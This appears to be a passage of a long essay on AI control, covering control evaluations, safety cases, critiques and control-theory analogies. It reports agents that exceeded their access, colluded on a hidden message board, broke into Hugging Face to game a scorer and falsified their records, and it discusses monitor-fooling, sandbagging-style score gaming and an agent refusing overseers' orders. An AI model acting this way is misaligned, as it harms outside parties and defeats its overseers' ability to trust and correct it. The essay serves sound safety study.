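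The response matters as much as the detection. If the company patches the system after each catch and withdraws the model only after the tenth, and the patches don't help, the chance of a success rises to about 10%. If it never withdraws the model, the catches alone don't lower the risk. Speed matters too, because a thousand copies could all make their first attempt before anyone has read the first alert. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If they all use the same plan, and the 1% is the chance that the plan works at all, the overall risk stays near 1%. A test result given only as a percentage doesn't distinguish these two cases.

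### From a test result to a safety case

A company can use a control evaluation as evidence in a safety case for a particular deployment. Clymer and colleagues require the estimated probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period to be below a threshold, such as 0.1%. They expect developers to argue first that their models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once that stops being true, developers can argue that their safeguards would prevent one.

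For the coding agent, the main claim would be that it will not get the model's weights off the company's servers during the next six months, even if it tries. The evaluation produces a number, and the four premises, each supported by its own evidence, connect that number to the claim. The company also has to argue that nobody can steal the model, since a thief could run it without any safeguards. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* gives much the same central steps: the estimated risk is below the threshold, and the red team was competent enough for the estimate to serve as an upper bound.

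With the invented numbers above, the coding agent would fail a threshold of 0.1%, because its risk is 1.04%. At the same detection rate, the company would need about 3,150 clean attempts to pass. It could instead argue that the model has only a small chance of scheming and multiply the risk by that chance. Balesni and colleagues advise using such arguments only as additional support, because researchers do not agree on how to make a strong argument that a model is aligned.

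A low number from the test is also less reassuring than it looks. Redwood Research guesses that if its evaluations put the risk from a scheming model below 1%, the real figure would probably be 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might be wrong. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all four premises hold, in which case the risk is 1%, and that otherwise the risk is 50%:

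0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

Nearly all of that comes from the chance that a premise is false. More attempts by the same red team could reduce the 1%, but not the other five percentage points. A company in this position would do better to spend its money on a stronger red team, a more realistic test or a shutdown drill.

Outsiders can check such a case only if the company publishes the details. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI companies, Kaur found only one result reported with both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the company's own case. They also want auditors to keep checking after approval and to withdraw approval if the evidence changes. In Balesni and colleagues' scheme, the red team can keep proposing attacks after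 deployment, and the judge can pause the deployment while the company tests them.

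## The argument for treating a model as an adversary

A company that runs control evaluations has already decided to plan for a hostile model. The case for that decision has four premises:

1. Developers cannot yet rule out that a capable model is scheming.
2. Safeguards that hold against a scheming model also hold against lesser failures.
3. Developers can have such safeguards at an acceptable cost.
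4. The safeguards reduce a large enough share of the total risk to deserve priority.

If all four are true, developers should design their safeguards as if the model were an adversary, whether or not they believe that it is one. The first three premises amount to a comparison of benefits and costs, in which safeguards are worth having if:

P(scheming) × reduction in P(catastrophe | scheming) × harm of a catastrophe + benefit against other failures > cost of the safeguards

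Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is scheming, and that safeguards cut a schemer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 40% to 2%. The overall risk then falls by 1.9 percentage points, which would justify a lot of expense if the catastrophe is bad enough. The fourth premise is a stronger claim, because a safeguard can be worth its cost and still be a worse use of the money than something else.

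### How likely scheming has to be

The first premise rests mostly on the weakness of alignment tests, which a scheming model could pass. Since the premise is about what developers know, it could be true even if every current model is honest. But developers sensibly ignore most of the unlikely things they can't rule out, so the argument also needs scheming to be likely enough to matter.

Even the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a prominent critic of the field, grants something close to that. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he writes that many researchers put the chance of successful scheming by early, very capable AIs at 2% to 20%, a range he finds "pretty sensible". He later added that he expects such scheming to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, whereas Shlegeris expects the opposite. These estimates are guesses, but even 2% is a high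 probability for a catastrophe.

### Malice and ordinary mistakes

The second premise seems logical because an agent could do on purpose anything it can do by accident. If no deliberate plan would cause a certain harm, no accident should cause it either. For example, a backup that a hostile agent can't delete is also safe from a clumsy agent. This reasoning covers only the harms on the company's list, which may leave out everyday nuisances such as an agent overwriting a colleague's work.

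The company may also respond differently to a schemer than to an honest agent that makes mistakes, so safeguards that are good enough for the schemer may be too weak for the honest agent. In AI control, catching an attempt counts as a success because the company can then withdraw the model, but few companies would withdraw a useful model over an honest mistake. Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of dangerous actions. A schemer that loses its access when caught may get only one attempt. If an honest agent stays in use and makes one dangerous mistake a day, there is a 63% chance that at least one will get past the safeguards within 100 days.

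Google DeepMind's review of a million coding-agent tasks suggests that blunders are much more common than adversarial behavior. Shah and Flynn report that most events the monitor flagged did not stem from adversarial intent, and that misinterpretation or overeagerness was often the cause. They give no counts and do not describe the remaining events, although The Decoder reported that the review found no malice.

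The result partly supports the second premise, since a monitor designed for rogue agents proved useful against mistakes. Google DeepMind used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor helps the company respond to problems such as unintentional data deletion.

However, defences against malice don't always suit mistakes. If the company blocks an honest agent's action, it should explain why, so that the agent can do the job properly, but the same explanation would help a schemer learn what the monitor catches. Keeping the safeguards secret hinders a schemer but leaves an honest agent guessing about what it may do. Many mistakes also have simpler remedies, such as asking for confirmation before deleting anything.

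Defenders of control can reply that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 flagged events are mistakes costing $1,000 each, and one is sabotage costing $100 million. The sabotage is 0.1% of the events but causes about 99% of the damage. A saboteur can wait until an action will do the most harm, whereas a mistake hits a valuable target only by chance. This is a good reason not to design safeguards around the most common failure. But the argument depends on an estimate of how often costly sabotage happens, which the million tasks don't provide.

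### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

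In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

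"Insider" describes these agents fairly well from OpenAI's perspective, since they misused access the company had given them for their tasks, but to Hugging Face they were ordinary intruders.

It is more doubtful whether the agents were "scheming". They were certainly misaligned, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent, working from a computer that agents had already hacked, asked the board for permission to email a researcher for data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

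The agents also falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the examples that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small tests. The agents aimed this deception at the automated scorer, and they often reasoned about evading automated security checks. The investigators found only rare and weak attempts to deceive people, but no agent tried to alert a human. The investigators may have missed subtler deception because they relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and nearly all the transcripts came from a single week.

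Some of these agents probably were scheming under Shaffer Shane and colleagues' broad definition, which requires only misalignment and concealment from developers or users. Redwood Research uses a narrower definition, in which a schemer chooses actions that improve its chances of eventually seizing power. The agents in July seem to have acted to get a passing score, so they don't fit that definition.

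Opinions differ on how much this matters. One reader of Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that describing the incident as anything but a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. Cotra, one of the three investigators, agrees that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had cared about fooling people rather than the scorer. She expects that leading agents will probably be able to run a hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months, though the incident doesn't establish this.

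The agents' motive was close to the "overeagerness" that Shah and Flynn found in their much milder cases. An innocent-sounding explanation for an agent's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the behaviour can do.

The incident supports the second premise in one respect, because treating the agents as adversaries would probably have led OpenAI to better defences, even though the agents weren't schemers in Redwood Research's sense. OpenAI ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was. A company that expected its agents to collude would have had a strong reason to investigate the first unauthorised messages.

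Another obvious remedy is to let an agent report that a task is impossible and stop, but planning for an adversary would not have suggested it. OpenAI identifies its agents' persistence on impossible tasks as a key cause. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The second premise is therefore true of much of the protection, but not all of it.

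### What the safeguards cost

Redwood Research based the third premise on its early experiments, in which its techniques made a model substantially safer without reducing its performance much. It also expected that companies would not need a fundamental research breakthrough. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* similarly describes control as "really tractable" compared with alignment, partly because people have long worked on stopping insiders from stealing data and on protecting national security secrets.

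Besides reducing a model's performance, safeguards cause delays and take up the time of the people who review alerts. Some work is also hard to do with every safeguard in place. OpenAI reduced its safeguards in July to find out what its models were capable of.

Weak safeguards also ended up taking time and resources. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and put significantly more computing power into monitoring. It has not published a figure that could be used to compare this with the time and resources better safeguards would have taken beforehand.

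What counts as acceptable also depends on who bears the losses. OpenAI decided how much protection to use, but Hugging Face suffered the break-in. A company that considers only its own losses will tend to use too little protection, so the third premise can be true for society before it is true for the company.

### Wentworth's case against control research

Wentworth objects mainly to the fourth premise. He divides the future into two stages. In the first, companies build AIs that are roughly as capable as people and can greatly speed up research. In the second, they build superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has first solved some hard alignment problems. Control research deals with scheming in the first stage, and he thinks most of the danger lies in the second.

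Control could still help if it allowed people to use the first AIs to solve the later problems. But Wentworth thinks this plan will most likely fail without any scheming. In his scenario, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence and gets what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company can't safely test the answer, because that would mean building a superintelligence, so it trusts the answer and goes ahead. In one variation, the AI flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In another, the researchers correctly conclude that the AI isn't scheming, but that doesn't mean its answers are right.

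Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations, but an unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of the effort in safety research. He considers it robustly good to stop early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research. An escaped AI might push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have avoided. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control, but treats getting it out of an honest model as a separate problem. Much of the slop problem Wentworth described therefore falls outside control. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had really argued for his own view of how likely scheming was.

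One commenter on Wentworth's essay tried to quantify the disagreement by assuming a 10% risk in the first stage, a 99% risk in the second, and that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving whichever stage it was spent on. The table also applies the doubling assumption to two lower estimates of the second-stage risk.

| Risk in the second stage | Chance of surviving both stages | With a billion more for control | With a billion more for alignment |
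|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 47% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 85% | 85% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of research were well worth funding. But in the first row, money does about 18 times as much good when spent on alignment, which supports Wentworth's view of which should take priority. Money does equal good in both only when the later stage is no more dangerous than the first.

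The model leaves out some points in control's favour. It treats the two stages as independent, although an escape in the first could make the second more dangerous, and controlled AIs might do some of the alignment research. It also assumes that a billion dollars buys as much progress in one field as in the other. If control is much more tractable, it may deserve more money than the table suggests. The fourth premise is most convincing as the modest claim that control deserves a substantial share of the effort but not necessarily the largest, and Shlegeris was defending little more than that.

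Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had raised related doubts in a 2024 dialogue with Greenblatt, *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*. He worried that developers would build very powerful AIs first and work out what to do with them afterwards. Greenblatt agreed that developers needed a plan. He suggested that they might use the controlled AIs to make AI trustworthy enough to run without human involvement, or work with governments to prevent anyone from building more powerful systems for a long time.

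Habryka was also uneasy about making it normal for researchers to work with schemers every day. A scheming AI would have a reason to make people's thinking about alignment worse, and researchers would be relying on that thinking to decide whether they were safe. Greenblatt called this "a pretty serious concern", but thought an AI would find it hard to mislead people consistently because training would tend to remove the habit. Habryka was also not confident that training a model not to escape would make it safer, since it might learn to hide its attempts better.

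### Safeguards as a reason to deploy

Control might also make companies willing to deploy models they ought to leave switched off. Suppose safeguards cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 2% per deployment. If a company responds by deploying six such models instead of one, the total risk rises to about 11%, which is higher than the original 10% even though each deployment is safer.

Whether this happens depends on what the company would have done without the safeguards. If it would have deployed the model anyway, the safeguards are a clear gain. For the developers in Redwood Research's emergency plans, who knowingly deploy schemers, evidence of scheming has no direct value because it won't lead them to shut the model down. Such planning is sensible, but a company could treat having a plan as permission to deploy such a model.

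The discussion of Wentworth's essay also raises the worry that control will prevent small disasters that might have frightened people into being more careful. The Hugging Face break-in attracted that kind of attention. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) quotes a United Nations scientific panel that ranked the break-in among "the clearest real-world warnings yet" about people losing control of AI. With better safeguards, the public might never have heard of the break-in.

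Supporters of control reply that alignment research could prevent the same small disasters, and few people consider that a reason to stop alignment research. Control may also catch an AI attempting harm, which would provide a warning without the damage. But the warning reaches other people only if the company publishes what it caught, and companies don't always have an incentive to publish. Requiring them to report serious attempts would be better than letting accidents happen so that people learn from them, which would be reckless.

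### Whether it is right to control a model

The four premises present control as a means to safety but do not address whether it wrongs the thing being controlled. The philosopher Sven Nyholm raised this question in 2022. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument: people usually assume that having control over AI is good and losing it is bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people is not, and slavery is the extreme case. If some AIs were persons, developers would face a dilemma, because it might be dangerous not to control them and wrong to do so.

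Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons. His main concern is humanlike robots, because complete control over something that represents a person may be objectionable even if it has no mind. This version of the objection has little force against controlling a coding agent, which doesn't look like a person. The objection to control would be much stronger if the agent had interests of its own.

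In a reply published in 2023, Vacek argued that people neither want nor should want complete control over an AI. Limited but considerable control is enough, and it can be acceptable even over human beings. Parents control their children to some extent, and the head of a research project makes sure its members do the work. AI control is usually limited in this way, since it aims to prevent certain harms rather than dictate everything the model does. But an employee has normally agreed to the job, is paid and can leave. None of this is true of a model, so the comparison with employment justifies less than it appears to.

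*Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) is more pessimistic. It argues that justice between humans and humanlike artificial agents would be far harder to achieve than justice among humans, because the agents' capabilities would differ so greatly from ours.

The objection also came up in the discussion of Wentworth's essay, where one commenter feared that control would create "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus". A defender of control replied that the actual techniques are objectionable only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. This seems to overlook that an AI might also object to the work itself. The defender accepted that developers should try to understand what AIs want and satisfy it where they can, for instance by preserving a model's weights so they can compensate it later. If an AI didn't want to work even for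 the compensation offered, the situation would be bad, and control would further weaken the AI's bargaining position.

Such compensation requires developers and the AI to trust each other. Greenblatt noted in the dialogue with Habryka that developers may not be able to easily convince an AI that a deal is real. Control evaluations could make this harder, since they give models good reason to suspect that a situation is staged.

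AI welfare and AI safety can also conflict more directly. Habryka imagined an AI telling its testers that training or inspecting it violated its privacy or dignity. Some staff would find this persuasive, and a schemer could use it to weaken the safeguards. Greenblatt proposed a separate welfare department that would talk to the AI about its preferences, while developers trained the AI not to argue against safety measures anywhere else. This would let the AI complain while making its complaints less useful for manipulation. But if the training carried over to conversations with the welfare department, the AI's silence there would no longer be good evidence that it had no complaints.

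## Control in control theory

Control engineers usually use "control" to mean feedback control, which steers a system towards a target by measuring its state and correcting any deviation. A thermostat does this, as do much more complex systems in aircraft and nuclear reactors. Researchers in AI control, by contrast, ask only whether a model could cause a named harm if it tried.

### The feedback loop

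Suppose the AI company wants to keep its server room at a target of 20°C. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the temperature. A small computer (the controller) compares the reading with the target and calculates how much to heat or cool the room, and an air-conditioning unit (the actuator) heats or cools it by that amount. The servers give off heat, which is a disturbance, meaning an influence that pushes the temperature away from the target. The thermometer then measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats.

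Let x be the error, the number of degrees by which the room is above its target. If the controller corrects a fraction k of the error each minute and the servers add d degrees, then:

x(next) = x − kx + d

With k = 0.5 and d = 1, a room that starts on target is 1 degree too warm after a minute, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it settles at 2. At that point the air conditioning removes the one degree a minute that the servers add. A stronger controller, with k = 1, would reduce the remaining error to 1 degree.

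The controller responds to the temperature, whatever the source of the heat. If someone leaves a door open in July, the temperature rises and the air conditioning runs more.

### Stability, controllability and observability

A loop is stable if the effect of a disturbance dies out over time instead of growing. In the server room, that effect is multiplied by 1 − k every minute, so the loop is stable only if k is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, the effect halves each minute. With k = 2.5, it is multiplied by −1.5, so the controller overshoots by more each time and the room swings between hotter and colder extremes.

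A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán gave a test for systems that follow a linear rule:

x(next) = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers describing the state, such as the temperature errors in n rooms, and u lists the inputs, such as the settings of the air conditioners. The matrix A describes how the state would change without any input, and the matrix B describes how the inputs affect it. The system is controllable if:

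rank [B  AB  A²B  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns cover. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs can push the state immediately, the columns of AB are the directions those pushes carry it one step later, and so on. Powers of A beyond n − 1 add no new directions, so the test can stop there.

Suppose two server rooms share a wall, and only the first has an air conditioner. Each minute, each room keeps 80% of its own error and picks up 10% of its neighbour's through the wall. B is then the column (1, 0) and AB is (0.8, 0.1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. If the wall were a perfect insulator, AB would be (0.8, 0), the rank would be 1, and the air conditioner could not affect the second room. The test does not account for practical limits, so a controllable system may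 still need more cooling than any real machine could supply.

Observability is the matching property for measurement. A system is observable if its full state can be worked out from its inputs and sensor readings over time. If the readings are y = Cx, where the matrix C describes what the sensors measure, the system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. With the ordinary wall, a thermometer in the first room is enough to work out the temperature in both, because the second room affects how the first room's temperature changes. Gilbert (1963) described an uncontrollable part of a system as one that the inputs can't influence, and an unobservable part as one that can't be detected in the outputs.

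"Controllable" in this sense differs greatly from "controlled" in AI control, and in one respect it is nearly the opposite. Suppose the coding agent is the controller and the company's computers are the system it acts on. The company wants some states to be unreachable through the agent's inputs, such as one where a copy of the model's weights is on an outside server.

### A false sensor

So far the thermometer has been honest. If an attacker adds a false offset a to its readings, the controller responds to x + a instead of x:

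x(next) = x − k(x + a) + d

Setting x(next) equal to x gives the error at which the room settles, and adding a gives the reading:

x = d/k − a

reading = x + a = d/k

With k = 0.5, d = 1 and a = 0, the actual and measured errors both settle at 2. If the attacker makes the thermometer read ten degrees too low, so that a = −10, the actual error settles at 12 while the measured error is still 2. The room is then at 32°C, but the display shows 22°C.

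| Case | k | d | a | True error | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Much hotter servers | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| False sensor | 0.5 | 1 | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| False sensor, stronger controller | 1 | 1 | −10 | 11 | 1 |

Much hotter servers and a false sensor both leave the room 12 degrees too warm, but only the hotter servers show up in the reading. Engineers build the loop to absorb disturbances, and a stronger controller absorbs more of them because a larger k makes d/k smaller. A larger k doesn't change the sensor's error, a, so with the false sensor, even a controller that brought the reading to zero would leave the room 10 degrees too warm.

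The attacker can overheat the room without touching the air conditioning, by falsifying the sensor's readings. When the false readings begin, they show the room as 8 degrees too cold, so the controller starts heating it. The first reading of −8 might alert someone, though a gradual change would be harder to notice. After that, the loop is stable and would still pass the tests for controllability and observability, because those tests assume the sensor is accurate.

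A safety test is also a kind of sensor, and a scheming model can falsify the reading. Developers who train such a model until it scores well are in the same position as the controller in the hot room, because more training might raise the score without making the model safer.

### Robust and secure control

Control engineers use robust control to design systems that work acceptably under the worst disturbance within a stated bound. In the server room, if the disturbance never exceeds one degree a minute in either direction and k is 0.5, an error that starts within 2 degrees will stay within 2 degrees, whatever pattern the disturbance follows. This is close to the reasoning in AI control, where researchers also consider the worst available plan rather than the average one.

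In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) object that robust control generally treats disturbances as natural and bounded, whereas an attacker can send a false value of any size. They reject the usual alternative, a probability model of the disturbance, for a similar reason. In a real attack on a control system in January 2000, an attacker broke into the controllers of a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, and flooded a hotel's grounds, a park and a river with about a million litres of sewage.

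Fawzi and colleagues write the sensor readings as y = Cx + e, where each entry of e is zero for an uncompromised sensor and can take any value for one an attacker has captured. They limit only the number of captured sensors and assume the attacker holds the same ones throughout. The system can recover its true state despite q captured sensors if any two different states would produce different readings, at some point, on more than 2q sensors.

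Suppose one thermometer in the server room reads 22°C and another reads 32°C. Either could be wrong, so the two readings don't establish the room's temperature. If a third also reads 32°C, and at most one of the three is false, the room must be at 32°C. No system can correct for false readings from half or more of its sensors. Almost all linear systems can correct for any number below half, given enough readings, so such a system with five sensors can tolerate two false ones. If no sensors are false, the condition for recovering the system's state reduces to ordinary observability.

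Finding the true state can still be hard. The most reliable method is to find the smallest set of captured sensors that would explain the readings, but this becomes impractical for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster calculation that works under stricter conditions.

Five AI monitors could tolerate two dishonest ones by the same arithmetic, but this depends on assuming that at most two are dishonest, which is a poor assumption for copies of the same model. The method also requires knowing A and C, the rules linking the room's state to its readings, and nobody has comparable rules for a large AI model.

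### Steering a model and preventing harm

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that alignment research should use formal control theory much more. Red-team tests and similar experiments provide evidence about particular models under particular conditions, but they don't prove that a system is safe in general. Perrier would divide an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware up to society, and specify what people can measure and adjust at each one.

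One of the paper's examples treats training as a feedback loop. The state w is the model's weights, the input u is the adjustment made at each training step, and y is a safety score:

w(next) = w − u + noise

y = c·w + noise

The numbers in c describe how each weight affects the score y, and the controller chooses adjustments that keep y near a target, such as a low toxicity score. Perrier presents this as a toy model. In a real network, c isn't a known list of fixed numbers, and the effect of one weight depends on the others.

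Perrier expects critics to call such methods infeasible for systems this complicated, and replies that stochastic control, which models uncertainty explicitly, can give high-probability bounds where absolute guarantees are impossible. This is a fair answer for random uncertainty, but the objection that Fawzi and colleagues raised against probability models would apply to a model that deliberately games its safety score. For deception, Perrier suggests game theory, which seems a better fit.

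Even if this programme succeeded, its results would mostly differ in kind from those of AI control. Keeping a model's behaviour near a target is steering, and much of it belongs to alignment. AI control aims to prevent a list of named harms, which need not involve steering the model. A coding agent that writes mediocre code would fail a control engineer's standard but could still meet AI control's. The Singapore Consensus uses "control" broadly enough to cover both.

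### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues wanted a definition of control that would also cover people and institutions, since a government can be "in control" without having a thermometer or an actuator. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be inevitable, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling it.

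On this definition, being in control has four requirements:

- The person or group must be able to set goals, and to change them when circumstances change.
- There must be a working control loop, which senses the situation, makes decisions and intervenes.
- The system must have "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to counteract whatever the environment does.
- The goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

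The third requirement comes from the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks the variety to keep a room warm. So does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes a reading once a year or whose owner never lets it run at full power.

The third and fourth requirements can conflict. A delivery company that dictates every turn keeps its drivers closely aligned with its plans but leaves them less able to cope with a closed road. Giving a coding agent very narrow permissions creates much the same problem.

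People could lose control in this sense even if every model stayed controlled in Redwood Research's sense. Suppose a scientific journal has enough editors to assess 100 papers a month, and cheap AI writing tools raise submissions to 1,000. The backlog grows by 900 papers a month, and the journal can no longer reliably do its job, although no model has escaped, hacked anything or disobeyed an instruction. Chin and colleagues report that this has begun to happen. Mass-produced papers have overwhelmed moderators, and one large open archive now accepts computer-science surveys and position papers only after they pass peer review elsewhere. Courts face a similar problem because fake evidence is easy to generate and hard to check.

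People can also lose their own capacity. Chin and colleagues cite a trial in which participants practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. A company whose engineers stopped reading code might have the same problem if it had to switch off its coding agent.

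Conversely, the well-meaning model with every company password is uncontrolled, yet while it cooperates, people may set and achieve their goals more easily than before. Chin and colleagues accept that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It is doubtful that humanity could do so "reliably" with such a model, since its control would depend entirely on the model's continued goodwill.

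The definition's breadth is also its main weakness. By this definition, a delivery driver who skids on a wet road has lost control, and so has a government that can't pass a bill. Chin and colleagues deal with this by always asking who has lost control and at what level, and they note that a small loss often leaves higher goals intact. This makes the definition more useful for diagnosing what went wrong in an institution than for deciding whether a particular coding agent is safe to run.

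### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers traditionally explained accidents by looking for the part that broke. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead proposed that accidents happen when a system's controls fail to keep it within safe limits. These controls include managers, regulators and procedures as well as machines. In the server room with the false sensor, the controller and the air conditioner both work exactly as designed, but the controller's picture of the room, which Leveson calls its "process model", is wrong.

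Her accident model is called STAMP, and its method for finding hazards is called STPA. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what feedback it returns. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which come in four kinds: a necessary action isn't taken, an action creates a hazard, an action comes at the wrong time, or an action lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe control action.

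In an AI system, shutting down a model is a control action. A company might never take it because it depends on the model's work, or overseers might take it too late because the model acts faster than they do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the causes of loss of control. Other causes include overseers underestimating a model's abilities, and people relaxing safeguards after a quiet period because they mistake luck for proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

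The paper applies its list to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to scan chat messages for bomb threats. In one scenario, the agent behaves well only on the messages it expects people to check, which is another case of a false sensor. In another, the overseers order the agent to flag every message containing a certain word. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the human analysts with false alarms, so it doesn't comply. The overseers notice, and they still have the authority to force the order through. They do so because their process model is wrong, and this makes a missed bomb threat more likely.

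AI control has begun to borrow from this approach and could borrow more, since its definition barely covers managers who ignore an alarm or let a safeguard lapse. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Simon Mylius used STPA to examine a coding agent that might plant hidden flaws in software. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

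The evidence for the 2025 list itself is thinner. Its creators tested it on a case they had invented and did not compare it with other methods. They also limited it to cases where people oversee a system that contains AI, leaving out colluding agents, malicious humans and AI controllers. They say no such method can guarantee finding every hazard, and they leave open whether theirs would work for a superintelligence.

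Leveson's account of how controls decay may be the part of her work most relevant to an AI company. She found that safety controls often weaken gradually while nothing goes wrong, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. Fixing only the fault that triggered the accident does not change the organisation that let the other weaknesses build up. Regular audits, and reviews whenever something changes, can find such weaknesses earlier. For a coding agent, such changes include a new model, wider permissions, or a monitor that someone switched off and forgot to switch back on.

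## Control in aviation and nuclear work

Aviation and the nuclear industry used the word "control" for dangerous machines long before AI researchers did. Aircraft and reactors don't plan against their operators, so the word usually refers to steering, communication or safekeeping. The main exception is the control of nuclear weapons, which also has to guard against misuse by people authorised to handle them.

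### Loss of control in flight

The pilots and the autopilot control an aircraft's path and its attitude, or how far it is pitched up or down and banked to one side. Investigators classify accidents with a taxonomy from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, and CAST, a safety group of governments and companies. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) defines loss of control in flight as "loss of aircraft control while, or deviation from intended flightpath, in flight". The category covers only extreme deviations, and an aircraft that merely misses its assigned altitude usually belongs under navigation errors. It always includes stalls, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

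A crew can also crash without losing control. If pilots fly a working aircraft into a mountain they haven't seen, investigators call it "controlled flight into terrain", because the aircraft went where the crew steered it. *Loss of Control in Flight*, by Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield, reports that 84% of such accidents between 2012 and 2016 were fatal, compared with 90% of loss-of-control accidents.

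The taxonomy puts hijacking, sabotage and suicide in a separate security category. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot had full control of the aircraft, and the captain could not get back in through the cockpit door, which airlines had reinforced against hijackers. AI control covers this kind of case, in which an insider uses legitimate access to cause a disaster, but aviation's definition of loss of control excludes it.

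Aviation bodies disagree about whether a crew that recovers has lost control. *Loss of Control In-flight*, from the airline trade association IATA, covers only accidents with an "unrecoverable deviation" from the intended path. Belcastro (2014), in the NASA presentation *Aircraft Loss of Control*, specifies that loss of control can be recoverable. This broader definition gives researchers more near misses to learn from. Belcastro's team found 275 accidents and incidents between 1996 and 2010, with 7,185 deaths on board. Inappropriate crew action or inaction contributed to 58% of these events, and system or component failures contributed to 43%.

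### Five flight envelopes

In 2004 the engineers Wilborn and Foster proposed a way to identify loss of control from flight data. As Macedo and colleagues describe it, the method plots ten variables on five charts. Each chart has a boundary, called an envelope, that encloses normal flight, including the emergencies that manuals cover.

| Envelope | What it plots |
|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle of the wing to the airflow, against sideways slip |
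| Unusual attitude | Pitch against bank |
| Structural integrity | Airspeed against the load on the airframe |
| Dynamic pitch control | Pitch trend against the pilot's pitch input |
| Dynamic roll control | Bank trend against the pilot's roll input |

The limits for unusual attitude are a bank of 45 degrees to either side and a pitch between 10 degrees down and 25 degrees up. The method scales airspeed so that aircraft of different types can share a chart:

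scaled airspeed = (airspeed − stall-warning speed) ÷ (maximum operating speed − stall-warning speed)

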